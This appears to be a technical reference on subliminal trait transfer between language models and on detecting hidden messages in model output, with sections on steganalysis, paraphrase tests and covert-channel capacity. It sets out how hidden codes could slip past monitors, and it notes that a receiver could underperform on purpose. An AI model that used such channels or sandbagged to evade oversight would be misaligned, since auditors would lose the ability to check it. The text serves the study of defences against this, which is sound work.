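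2. The same weights affect how the teacher writes numbers. If its tendency to write some number is 3*a* + *b*, that tendency rises by 0.5.
3. The student still has the original weights, and training makes it imitate the teacher's numbers. Each weight moves in proportion to the gap of 0.5 and to its effect on the number. With a step size of 0.1, *a* rises by 0.15 and *b* by 0.05.
4. The student's liking for cats rises by 0.15 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.25, although it trained only on numbers.

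The result doesn't depend on choosing a particular number. If the tendency were *a* − *b*, the teacher's tendency would fall by 0.1. The student would lower *a* by 0.01 and raise *b* by 0.01, and the student's liking for cats would still rise by 0.01.

In general, let Δ be a small change to the teacher's weights, and let *J* describe how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The gap between teacher and student is then *J*Δ, and a training step of size η moves the student by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

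Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η|*J*Δ|²

which can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change. This relies on *J* being the same for both models. In a different student, the tendency to write the number might be *a* + *b* and the liking for cats *a* − 2*b*. Matching the teacher's rise of 0.5 would then raise both weights by 0.05 and *lower* the liking for cats by 0.05.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the principle in a small image network, and Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits and has three spare outputs that are left untrained. The student starts with the teacher's initial weights and trains only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it learns to classify digits.

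But the proof doesn't directly cover the animal experiments, because a teacher that gets its trait from an instruction has the same weights as the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that covers them in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They subtracted the model's average internal state under a neutral instruction from its average state under an instruction to love cats. The difference is a steering vector, like the one Akar used to push a model towards German. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's internal state in a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote, the numbers no longer passed on much of the preference.

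This would also explain why the base model matters, since the vector for cats may affect one model's numbers differently from another's. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo with its own vectors, it became worse at predicting the numbers Qwen wrote when it had the same traits.

The steering account is probably incomplete. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed only a little over half of the acquired preference. Blank and colleagues also reported that Qwen students didn't acquire a preference for animals whose vectors failed to steer the model, including rabbits and frogs. Feng and colleagues later got the preferences for both animals to transfer by using rank 1 and a suitable learning rate.

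Some students also learn more than a single steering vector seems able to provide. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network and then wrote unrelated text. A student trained on the teacher's token probabilities for this text explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 39% for a steering vector made for the task. On inputs halfway between those used in training, the student explained 29% and the vector 11%.

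### Students from other model families

The original experiments found no transfer when the teacher and student had different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with letter counting. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised another Qwen model's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, compared with 26.6% after training on a control model's answers. Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on the control's. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training on counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

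Later experiments found some transfer across model families, but much less than within a family. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama students on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. An experiment with 10,000 lists could easily miss an effect this small.

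Two copies of a model share their initial weights, their training text and the order of that text. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated these factors by using small open models whose developers had varied them. For each kind of teacher-student pair, they trained many students on number lists and counted how many gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median gain among those students only, so it overstates the typical effect.

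| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
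| OLMo: different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia with 160 million and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every kind of pair produced more of these students than chance would. There were 774 for Pythia and OLMo, while randomly relabelling the students and controls gave 229 or fewer in 95% of trials. Transfer therefore does not require shared initial weights, but using the same model helps a great deal. In OLMo, shared training text mattered at least as much as shared initial weights. These are small models, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language.

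A trait passes between model families more easily when the student learns from more than numbers. In another of their experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A liking for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, and when Tang, Anand and Paulo excluded the names from a similar test, almost nothing passed from the smaller Pythia to the larger one.

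Plain-English answers can also carry a preference from one model family to another, even after a filter removes direct references to it. Feng and colleagues examined a dataset of such answers from a teacher model that favoured Catholicism. About one answer in 200 contained words such as "grace" or "reverence", which hint at the subject. A person or another model could notice these hints, so the answers carry the preference partly through ordinary meaning that the filter missed.

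### Token entanglement

Zur and colleagues proposed a more specific mechanism, token entanglement, in which raising the probability of one token also raises that of an unrelated one. This can happen because a model calculates the scores for all the tokens in its vocabulary from an internal state with far fewer numbers than there are tokens, so it can't set every score independently. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". A teacher model that favors owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would become more likely to say "owl".

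The link also works without training, since "087" in a prompt can make a model favour owls. Tang, Anand and Paulo's study of Pythia and OLMo gives some further evidence that individual numbers matter. They measured how often a biased teacher began its replies with each number, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In larger chat models, earlier researchers found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies greatly reduced transfer, even though every number remained in the data. The order of the numbers or their connection to the prompt must therefore also matter in those models.

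Other results count against entanglement as the main cause. Blank and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after excluding entangled tokens from training. Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to "divergence tokens", the rare points in a list where teachers with different favourites would have written different tokens. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that transfer became stronger when teachers could use only single digits, even though this left few numbers to link to particular animals.

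Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested the entanglement idea across many traits. They scored how far each teacher favoured the numbers that prompt a given answer, then compared the scores with what students had learned. Across twelve settings, the correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.29. The effect of adding the teacher's steering vector to the untrained model was a much better predictor, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81. Entanglement may still contribute, because their score uses only the first number in each list and could miss longer patterns.

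### Transfer to related traits

A student can also acquire something close to the teacher's trait instead of the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong measured how much training raised the student's probability of giving each of 30 answers, averaging

log(probability after training / probability before)

over ten questions. In one experiment, a teacher that loved emerald raised "green" more than "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

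The student's preference rose most for the teacher's own trait in 24.7% of cases, compared with the 3.3% expected by chance among 30 traits. Large gains also clustered among similar traits, such as shades of one colour or cities in one region. A student's new preferences therefore indicate the general area of the teacher's trait fairly well, but they are a poor guide to the exact trait.

Students can also fail to pick up whether the teacher loved or hated something. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats, then asked the students which animal they loved. Students of the cat-loving teacher named cats in 42% of their answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Students did pick up the teacher's attitude to crimson, naming it as their favourite colour 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and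 3% if the teacher hated it.

### From number lists to pictures

Amjith and colleagues also tested whether a preference learned from numbers affects generated images. The Qwen-Image generator uses a language model to encode the user's caption. The researchers made copies of that language model, trained each copy on 100,000 number lists, and put the copies into the generator without changing the rest of it.

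The caption "My favorite cute creature" produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often with a student of the cat-loving teacher than with the original encoder. With students of teachers that loved owls, leopards, lions or tigers, selected captions produced the teacher's animal 4 to 10 points more often. Colours, patterns and art styles appeared only slightly more often, if at all. The researchers attribute the difference to how the generator uses the caption. Training adds nearly the same vector to every token, which can change the choice of animal, but the colour of a dress depends mainly on the token for "dress".

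This result shows that a trait can spread into a kind of output that the training data never included. It doesn't show transfer between model families, because the teacher and the encoder shared a base model.

### Recovering the trait from the student's weights

The student's weights can reveal a trait even when its pictures don't. Amjith and colleagues' method, the weight lens, needs the base model and the student's LoRA correction but not the number lists. For each candidate word *w*, they find the direction τ<sub>*w*</sub> that represents it in the base model's internal state. They then measure how strongly the correction writes in that direction, adding up the results for all the weight tables *m* that feed into the state:

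score(*w*) = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> |τ<sub>*w*</sub>ᵀΔ*W*<sub>*m*</sub>|²

The guess is the word with the highest score. In a test on 30 students with three animal and three colour traits, the correct word came first out of 12,688 English words for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the other six, a closely related word came first, "kitten" for the five cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. A random correction of the same rank did no better than chance.

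The lens also did better than questioning the students. When the researchers ranked 30 possible answers, the lens put the right one first for 25 students. The students' own answer probabilities put it first for at most 17, even after the researchers compared them with those of other students.

These conditions are favourable because each trait was a simple concept with a common name and all the students came from one base model. The lens may not work as well on a trait that no single word describes. For example, Dubiński and colleagues passed on a tendency to answer in French when a question contained a woman's name. Their students answered in French to 23.5% of questions with women's names and to none with men's names.

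### Learning from the lists without reading them

A person who reads a compressed document, or a model with the document in its prompt, can use it immediately. A subliminal student instead acquires its trait gradually, as each list of numbers slightly changes its weights to make those numbers more likely. These changes add up over thousands of lists, and the student never has to interpret any single list.

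A single list may contain almost nothing to interpret. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a biased teacher's lists from control lists. Given one of each, it would correctly tell which was which only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier may have missed subtler patterns, but a tendency too faint to identify one list can still have a large effect when it adds up over 10,000 lists in training.

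Learning the trait is also partly separate from learning to predict the numbers. When Feng and colleagues trained students repeatedly on the same lists, the students stopped getting better at predicting new lists within a few passes, but their preference for cats kept rising. More complicated traits can need far more data. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on only the numbers, without the teacher's probabilities, it first replied in French to women's names after about 3.4 million examples.

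In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Hu, Koyejo and Potts recover a trait from the teacher's data without training a student, by searching for a prompt that captures what the data would teach. This is closer to decoding, although a search program recovers the trait, which may amount to only a few bits spread over the whole dataset.

Two models that exchange messages while their weights stay fixed can't pass on a trait through this kind of training. The risk arises when a developer trains one model on another's output, which is common practice. Reading the data first may not reveal the trait, and the same data can have little effect with one training method and a strong effect with another. The developer therefore also needs to test the trained model.

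## Detecting a hidden message in model output

An auditor who suspects that a text contains a hidden message has three separate tasks: noticing that the text is abnormal, showing that it carries a message, and recovering the message. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. R1's gibberish from a faulty server was obviously abnormal but probably carried no message. Models can also hide messages in fluent text that looks normal.

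Steganalysis usually means only detecting that a message is present. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, describe it as a yes-or-no test that doesn't require the auditor to extract anything. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) likewise notes that someone may detect a message without being able to recover it. Detection can be enough, because an auditor who knows that a text carries a message can block it.

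A model can also fail to recover a message that is present. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, had three models write 7,200 answers to ordinary requests, each meant to hide a short message according to a given rule. Each model then tried to recover the messages from its own answers, using the same rule. A separate program, given every message, checked whether it could reconstruct the message from the text. In 168 cases, the program reconstructed a message that the model had failed to recover.

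The program's original checks missed many messages too, because the models often represented them in ways the rules hadn't specified. After reading the answers, the researchers added new checks, which reconstructed messages from 706 answers. A search this flexible might find a message in almost anything, so they also looked for unrelated messages in 1,500 texts and found none. An auditor normally doesn't know the message and can't run such a program, so a failed search is weak evidence that a text contains no hidden message.

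### How detectors score a text

The simplest detector is a perplexity screen, which flags text that a language model predicts unusually poorly. It would catch BabelTele, but it also needs a lower limit to catch repetition loops, which are unusually easy to predict. Yan and colleagues note that some researchers measure how far a text's perplexity is from that of ordinary text, in either direction, instead of assuming that lower is better. But a perplexity score doesn't show why a text is hard to predict, and a passage in a rare language may score as high as a coded message.

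A trained classifier learns from examples of ordinary and message-bearing text. It gives each text *x* a score *f*(*x*) and flags the text if

*f*(*x*) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the auditor chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more messages but raises more false alarms. Yan and colleagues reviewed 60 such methods. Early ones trained a neural network from scratch to pick up odd combinations of words, while most newer ones start from a language model that already has a general knowledge of text. One simply gave ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples and asked it about a new sentence.

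Classifiers are limited because they learn what messages look like in their training examples. Of the 60 methods, 46 used a collection of tweets and 43 used film reviews, both very different from a reasoning model's chain of thought.

Another approach compares two models' scores for the same text. If the subject is obscure, both models will probably assign the text a low probability, so the difference between their scores may change less than the scores themselves. An unusual difference therefore suggests a cause other than the subject. Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text, uses this kind of comparison. However, Dimgba and Williams (2026) point out in *STEGOGUARD-LM* that finding hidden messages is a different problem, because the auditor may have to distinguish two outputs of the same model, only one of which carries a message.

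### What a 2026 detector caught

Dimgba and Williams combined these approaches in one detector and tested it on 104 clean answers from two small open models, along with three versions of each answer that carried a hidden message. One version held a dense message of about one bit per token, another held a sparse message of one to four bits in the whole answer, and the third was an easy control that a fixed rule always detects. The detector used 17 measurements of each text from two other models, including perplexity, the differences between the two models' scores, and how well the answer fitted the prompt.

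The detector scored a random message-bearing answer above a random clean one 99% of the time for dense messages and 73% of the time for sparse ones, where guessing would give 50%. Using only measurements that involve one model at a time, it did so 89.1% of the time over all the messages. Adding the comparison between models and the fit to the prompt raised this only to 89.7%.

A detector also needs a threshold for flagging answers. Dimgba and Williams tried a strict one, set to give about 1% false alarms, and a more sensitive one. Another model then reworded the flagged answers to destroy any hidden message.

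| Answers the system rewrote | Dense messages stopped | Sparse messages stopped | Clean answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those flagged at the strict threshold | 51 of 104 | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |
| Those flagged at the sensitive threshold | 104 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| All of them | 104 of 104 | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |

At the strict threshold, the detector caught half of all messages, but that total includes the easy control. Without the control, it caught 52 of 208, or 25%. It flagged sparse messages at the same rate as clean answers, so a flag was not evidence of a sparse message. The system failed mostly because the detector rarely triggered rewriting, which was very effective when it happened.

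These rates would probably be lower for text from an unfamiliar model. Dimgba and Williams tested the detector on topics it hadn't seen in training, but the text came from the same two models and used the same hiding methods. They cite earlier research on how detectors lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, but didn't measure the loss themselves.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much an unfamiliar style can affect a model's accuracy, although on a different task. They trained a model to judge loan applications from ordinary summaries, and it was right 68% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 48% on summaries that another model had written in a longer, more analytical style, but rose to 65% when the judging model first rewrote each summary in its own style.

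### Cachin's criterion, and why gibberish fails it

These detectors all look for a statistical difference between ordinary and message-bearing text. Christian Cachin turned this idea into a definition of security in 1998. Let *P*₀ be the probability distribution of ordinary texts and *P*₁ that of texts with a hidden message. In the form that Anwar and colleagues give, a hiding method is ε-secure if

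*D*(*P*₁ ‖ *P*₀) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *P*₁(*x*) log [*P*₁(*x*) / *P*₀(*x*)] ≤ ε

If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of ordinary text and text carrying a hidden message is zero, the distributions are identical and no statistical test on the text can do better than guessing. Cachin calls this perfect security. Melamed and colleagues also used this divergence to compare evil twins with ordinary prompts. Yan and colleagues write it in the opposite direction, which generally gives a different value but is zero in the same case.

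The divergence limits how well *any* detector can do. If half of the texts carry messages and the logarithm is natural, the best possible detector is right at most this often:

½ + ½√(ε/2)

With ε = 0.02, for example, no detector can be right more than 55% of the time, however much computing power it has.

Gibberish hides messages very badly by this standard. Suppose a chatbot normally writes gibberish in one reply out of 10,000, and a sender uses gibberish for every hidden message. If the auditor checks only whether a reply is gibberish, the divergence is log(1/0.0001), or about 9.2. An auditor who flags all gibberish will catch every message and wrongly flag only 0.01% of ordinary replies. Checking other features of the text as well can't lower the divergence and may raise it. The divergence is infinite in the direction Yan and colleagues use, because most ordinary replies are prose and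 the sender never hides a message in prose.

A message hidden in gibberish is harder to detect if the system already writes a lot of gibberish. If a fifth of normal output were gibberish, as on R1's faulty server, the divergence in the same example would fall to log 5, or about 1.6, and an auditor who flagged all gibberish would wrongly flag a fifth of ordinary texts. Fixing the faults that produce gibberish therefore also makes these messages easier to detect.

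Cachin's criterion is difficult to apply to reasoning models because the auditor needs to know what ordinary text looks like. Anwar and colleagues point out that to collect a sample of ordinary reasoning, the auditor would already have to know which chains of thought contain no hidden message. A sample from one model may also not work for another, since reasoning styles vary so much. Even with a suitable sample, a perfectly secure method of hiding messages would defeat any detector that examines only the text.

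### Usable information and the steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what readers can do with a text rather than how it looks. They build on Xu and colleagues' idea of usable information, which, unlike mutual information, depends on whether a particular reader can make use of what a text contains. For someone who reads only English, translating a French document into English adds no mutual information but makes the document usable.

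To measure usable information, the auditor chooses a task with known answers and a way of scoring them, such as accuracy. The usable information in a text is then

(reader's best score with the text) − (reader's best score without it)

The auditor measures this for the receiver and for a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is

(receiver's usable information) − (sentinel's usable information)

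Suppose a sender knows whether the right decision is "buy" or "sell" and writes a string of gibberish. Without the string, the receiver and the sentinel each guess correctly 50% of the time. With it, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The string gives the receiver 40 percentage points of usable information and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 30 points. Anwar and colleagues also divide the gap by the receiver's usable information. Here that gives 30/40, or 0.75, which means the sentinel could not use three quarters of the information the receiver could.

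The gap would be zero if the string meant nothing, because both readers would stay at 50%, and also if it contained the plain English word "buy", because both would reach 100%. A string's strange appearance therefore affects the gap only if it makes the string more useful to one reader than to the other.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models they had trained to follow a series of coin flips while using code words for heads and tails. When the sentinel had learned none of the code words, the normalised gap was 0.92. When it had learned half of them, the chain of thought raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 points and the sentinel's by 37, for a normalised gap of 0.29. In another test, they made an untrained sentinel reason for longer. It worked out the code more often, and the gap shrank.

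Anwar and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher. The gap grew with more training examples, but was smaller when the sentinel was another version of GPT-4.1 than when it was a GPT-5 model. Related models may share habits that help them read one another's output, although Anwar and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference.

The result depends heavily on the choice of sentinel. Models from different developers read BabelTele about as well as the model that wrote it, so the gap should be close to zero if one of them is the sentinel. The gap would probably be positive with the university students, who found BabelTele harder to read. Anwar and colleagues suggest using people, or models that approximate human understanding, as the sentinel when the aim is to keep reasoning readable to people.

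A positive gap also doesn't show that the sender meant to hide anything, because the sentinel may just be a weaker model. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels of different abilities, since a gap that persists with very capable sentinels is better evidence of a hidden message.

### What the gap can miss

The auditor has to choose the right task. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in chains of thought but left the numbers readable. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to find the answer to a maths problem, because the numbers were enough, but it was large when the task was to detect remarks about being evaluated. They also prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them.

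A message may also be useful only when combined with information the receiver gets later, such as a fact about the system it is running on. If the auditor's test leaves that information out, the text doesn't help even the receiver, so the gap is zero. The gap is also zero if the message affects the receiver's behavior only after the test ends.

The gap measures a message's usefulness for the task, not its length. A single bit can produce a large gap if it settles an important decision, while a long watermark identifying the model's developer may produce none. Anwar and colleagues consider this an advantage for safety because an auditor mostly cares about messages that change what a model does.

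Both readers also have to do their best, which is hard to arrange. The gap would look smaller if the receiver deliberately underperformed, and larger if the sentinel needed better instructions to read the text. Instructions made a large difference when Tailor and colleagues gave models 72 texts with hidden messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 5 of the messages with the original instructions and 57 when the instructions explained how to extract them. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 16 to 30.

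Finally, the auditor needs access to the receiver. This is straightforward for a chain of thought, because the model that wrote it also uses it. For messages between models, the auditor may not know which model the sender is writing for. Tailor and colleagues gave three models the same 158 texts, nearly all by Gemini 3.5 Flash, along with the rule for decoding them. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. An auditor who chose Claude as the receiver would have concluded that almost none of the texts contained a message.

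### Paraphrasing a text to see what breaks

Another test is to paraphrase a text and see whether it becomes less useful. If a model reasons in a hidden code, rewording should lower its performance by destroying the code, but ordinary reasoning should survive.

According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic is the only leading developer that has publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning, and it uses a version of this method:

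1. Collect chains of thought that led to correct answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning.
2. Have another model paraphrase them.
3. Train one copy of the original base model on the unaltered chains of thought and another copy on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on new problems.

If models do equally well when their reasoning is paraphrased, any hidden code in it apparently wasn't necessary. This holds only if the paraphrasing removed the code and kept everything else.

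Anwar and colleagues tested that assumption with summaries of loan applications. They trained models to hide one fact about the applicant in the summary's formatting, wording or meaning, using two methods for each. Before paraphrasing, the receiver made the right decision every time. After a mild paraphrase, based on Anthropic's instructions, its accuracy was still between 84% and 100% for five of the six methods. A more aggressive paraphrase lowered accuracy to between 38% and 74% when the fact was hidden in formatting or wording. Accuracy stayed at 95% or more when the fact was hidden in the meaning, as we should expect, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

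The aggressive paraphrase also lost or changed important details in 16% of the summaries, as judged by a model. In one case, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses. A fall in performance could therefore be due to these errors or to the destruction of a code. Performance could also stay the same either because there was no code or because the code survived.

The steganographic gap was positive for all six methods, ranging from 27 to 52 points. The 52-point figure was too high because the sentinel performed poorly on the unfamiliar style of the summaries, and the gap fell to about 35 points after the sentinel rewrote them in its own style. The test was also somewhat biased towards finding a gap, since Anwar and colleagues knew what they had hidden and chose a task that depended on it. Codes that emerge on their own during training may be messier and easier to destroy by paraphrasing.

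Degenerate text creates a further problem, because a paraphraser has to understand a passage to preserve its meaning. Given o3's "they parted disclaim marinade", a paraphraser could copy the phrase, which would leave any code intact, delete it, or replace it with an invented meaning. If o3 then did worse, the cause might be that the paraphraser removed a code or that it added a false statement.

### Finding 100 messages in a million

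Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when hidden messages are rare. If 100 of a million texts carry a message, a detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 95 texts correctly and 9,999 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a message | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Without a message | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

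Fewer than 1% of the flagged texts carry a message. Checking them all would take an auditor 841 hours at five minutes each, or about 21 working weeks. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the flags to be correct.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem because researchers usually test detectors on samples in which many of the texts carry messages. Yan and colleagues caution that the common measures suit samples with roughly equal numbers of texts with and without messages. In Dimgba and Williams's test, three quarters of the texts carried messages, so a detector that flagged every text would have been right 75% of the time.

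Small tests also can't establish a very low false-alarm rate. Dimgba and Williams's detector flagged one of 104 clean answers, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.02% and 5%. A researcher would need to test about 30,000 clean texts without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%.

A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If the auditor ran the 10,094 flagged texts through another test with the same error rates and independent errors, about 90 real messages and 100 false alarms would remain. The benefit would be smaller if the same odd texts caused false alarms in both tests. Anwar and colleagues suggest first using a statistical screen that takes little compute, then measuring the steganographic gap only for suspicious cases.

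A sender that used only gibberish would be much easier to catch if gibberish were rare in ordinary text. In a set of a million ordinary texts and 100 with hidden messages, if one ordinary text in 10,000 were gibberish, flagging all gibberish would produce about 200 flags, half of them correct. If a fifth of the ordinary texts were gibberish, the same rule would produce about 200,000 flags.

### How oversight could still miss degenerate text

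Because gibberish is so easy to flag, a message hidden in it would probably go undetected only if the auditor handled the text badly. The simplest such failure is leaving the text unread. Agents that exchange messages all day can fill logs far faster than people can check them, so even flagged text may go unread.

An automatic filter might also discard degenerate text as noise. If it cleans only the auditor's copy, the receiver still gets the message and the auditor loses the evidence. If it removes the text before the receiver gets it, it blocks the message without anyone having to decode it. Users would usually lose little, since few people want gibberish, but the filter would also block useful shorthand such as BabelTele. Developers could keep a sample of what they remove and count how often each model produces it, because a sudden increase would be worth investigating.

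A model that monitors the text might also confabulate a harmless meaning when an auditor asks about a strange passage, and the auditor might accept it. Tailor and colleagues found a related problem even in a model that knew the decoding rule. They edited texts so that the hidden message changed by one character, for example from "me" to "ne". Gemini 3.5 Flash returned the original message in 44 of 58 cases and the edited one in four.

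When the researchers replaced the entire message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was using the texts. It probably recovered most of each message and then corrected the result to a more likely word. This correction would usually help with an accidental error, but it could make a monitor report a sensible word that the text doesn't contain. A monitor without the rule has less information to work from and could invent more. Developers could measure this by giving a monitor altered messages and random strings alongside real messages, and counting how often it reports something that isn't there.

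## How many bits could pass

A detector may show that a text carries a message without showing how much the message could convey. The measure for that is channel capacity, the greatest rate at which information can pass reliably. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, define it as

*C* = max [*H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)]

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about what the sender sent before anyone sees the output, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information, and the sender maximises it by choosing how often to use each symbol.

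Nobody knows all the ways one language model could affect another through text, so nobody can calculate *C* for that case. But the vocabulary sets an upper bound on *C*, and experiments give a lower bound.

### The vocabulary ceiling and the experimental floor

A sequence of *n* tokens from a vocabulary of size *V* can take at most *V*ⁿ forms, so it can carry at most *n* log₂ *V* bits (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*). That is about 17.6 bits per token for a vocabulary of 200,000, and 15.6 for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. To reach this limit, a sender would have to use every token equally often and a receiver would have to distinguish every possible sequence. Liu and colleagues add that the information a model can use in practice depends on the abilities of both the encoder and the reader.

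A sender that keeps to its normal probabilities to avoid detection can pass far fewer bits. If it would normally write one token 90% of the time and a second token 10% of the time, its choice between them can carry at most 0.47 bits. At 99% and 1%, the limit is 0.08 bits. Repetition loops can therefore carry very little of a message, because almost every token in them is predictable.

An experiment gives only a lower bound on how many bits could pass, because it shows what one receiver recovered on one task. A 20-token string can carry at most 352 bits, the limit set by the vocabulary size, but a test with a single yes-or-no question can demonstrate at most one bit. The true capacity could be anywhere between the two.

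### How computer security measures leaks

Computer security researchers have worked on similar problems since the 1970s. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) lists ways in which a program run on a customer's confidential data could leak that data to the program's owner. The program could encode the data in the bill for its services. It could also vary its load on the computer, which another program could detect as changes in speed. Lampson called the second route a covert channel because nobody intended it to transfer information. A model's written output is more like the bill, a legitimate channel that can carry extra information.

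Lampson thought that a strict format for bills could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures. Noise doesn't close a channel either, because as long as the program affects the computer's speed at all, a suitable code can get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly. Lampson therefore suggested limiting a channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative to blocking it.

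The US Defense Department later gave figures for this in its 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of those criteria, calls a rate above 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It calls rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and recommends that systems be able to audit any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

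*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), which the US government published to explain the criteria, describes a real case. In an operating system called Secure Xenix, two programs that weren't allowed to communicate shared a table of files in use, which had limited space. The sender could fill the table or leave room in it, and the receiver could find out which by trying to open a file. This channel could carry 47.6 bits per second.

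Gligor concedes that the Defense Department's limits don't rest on any specific policy, and argues that the right limit depends on the secret. A channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. For a key that stays in use for eight hours, Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second. But a channel of 10,000 bits per second might be tolerable in a system that holds 10,000 large satellite images, since it would leak less than 0.2% of them in an hour. US guidance still asks for an estimate of each channel's maximum rate (CSF Tools, *SC-31*).

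For a model that writes 100 tokens per second, the vocabulary ceiling is 1,760 bits per second, far above the guideline's threshold for a high rate. The same model would reach 1 bit per second with 0.01 bits per token. However, the vocabulary ceiling describes only what Gligor calls a potential channel, which is one found by analysing a system's design. A real channel is one that someone has found a way to use while the system runs.

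### Turning accuracy into bits

Suppose a sender holds one of *N* equally likely messages and a receiver identifies it with accuracy *p*. If the receiver's mistakes fall evenly on the other messages, the information that gets through is

*I* = log₂ *N* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1)]

The first term is the uncertainty at the start. The other two terms are negative unless the receiver is always right, and they subtract the uncertainty that remains after the receiver answers. For two messages and 75% accuracy, the formula gives 0.19 bits, as in the earlier example of "buy" and "sell". The estimates below are this reference's calculations from published accuracies and don't appear in the studies.

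*I* is the minimum information for a given accuracy, because more gets through if the mistakes cluster on a few wrong answers. Pei and colleagues prove a theorem about compact notations that leads to the same expression. To reach accuracy *p*, a model must generate text with at least this much information about the answer, whatever notation it uses. Dividing *I* by the most information one token can convey gives the minimum length of the text in tokens.

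DeepSeek answered 90.19% of four-option questions correctly when Zhu and colleagues gave it documents that GPT-5.4 had compressed. The calculation is

2 − 0.134 − 0.484 = 1.38 bits per question

DeepSeek answered 94.39% of the questions correctly from the original documents, which gives 1.60 bits per question. Compression therefore reduced this by about 0.2 bits, to 1.38. With only 214 questions, chance could also move the 1.38 estimate by about 0.2 bits in either direction.

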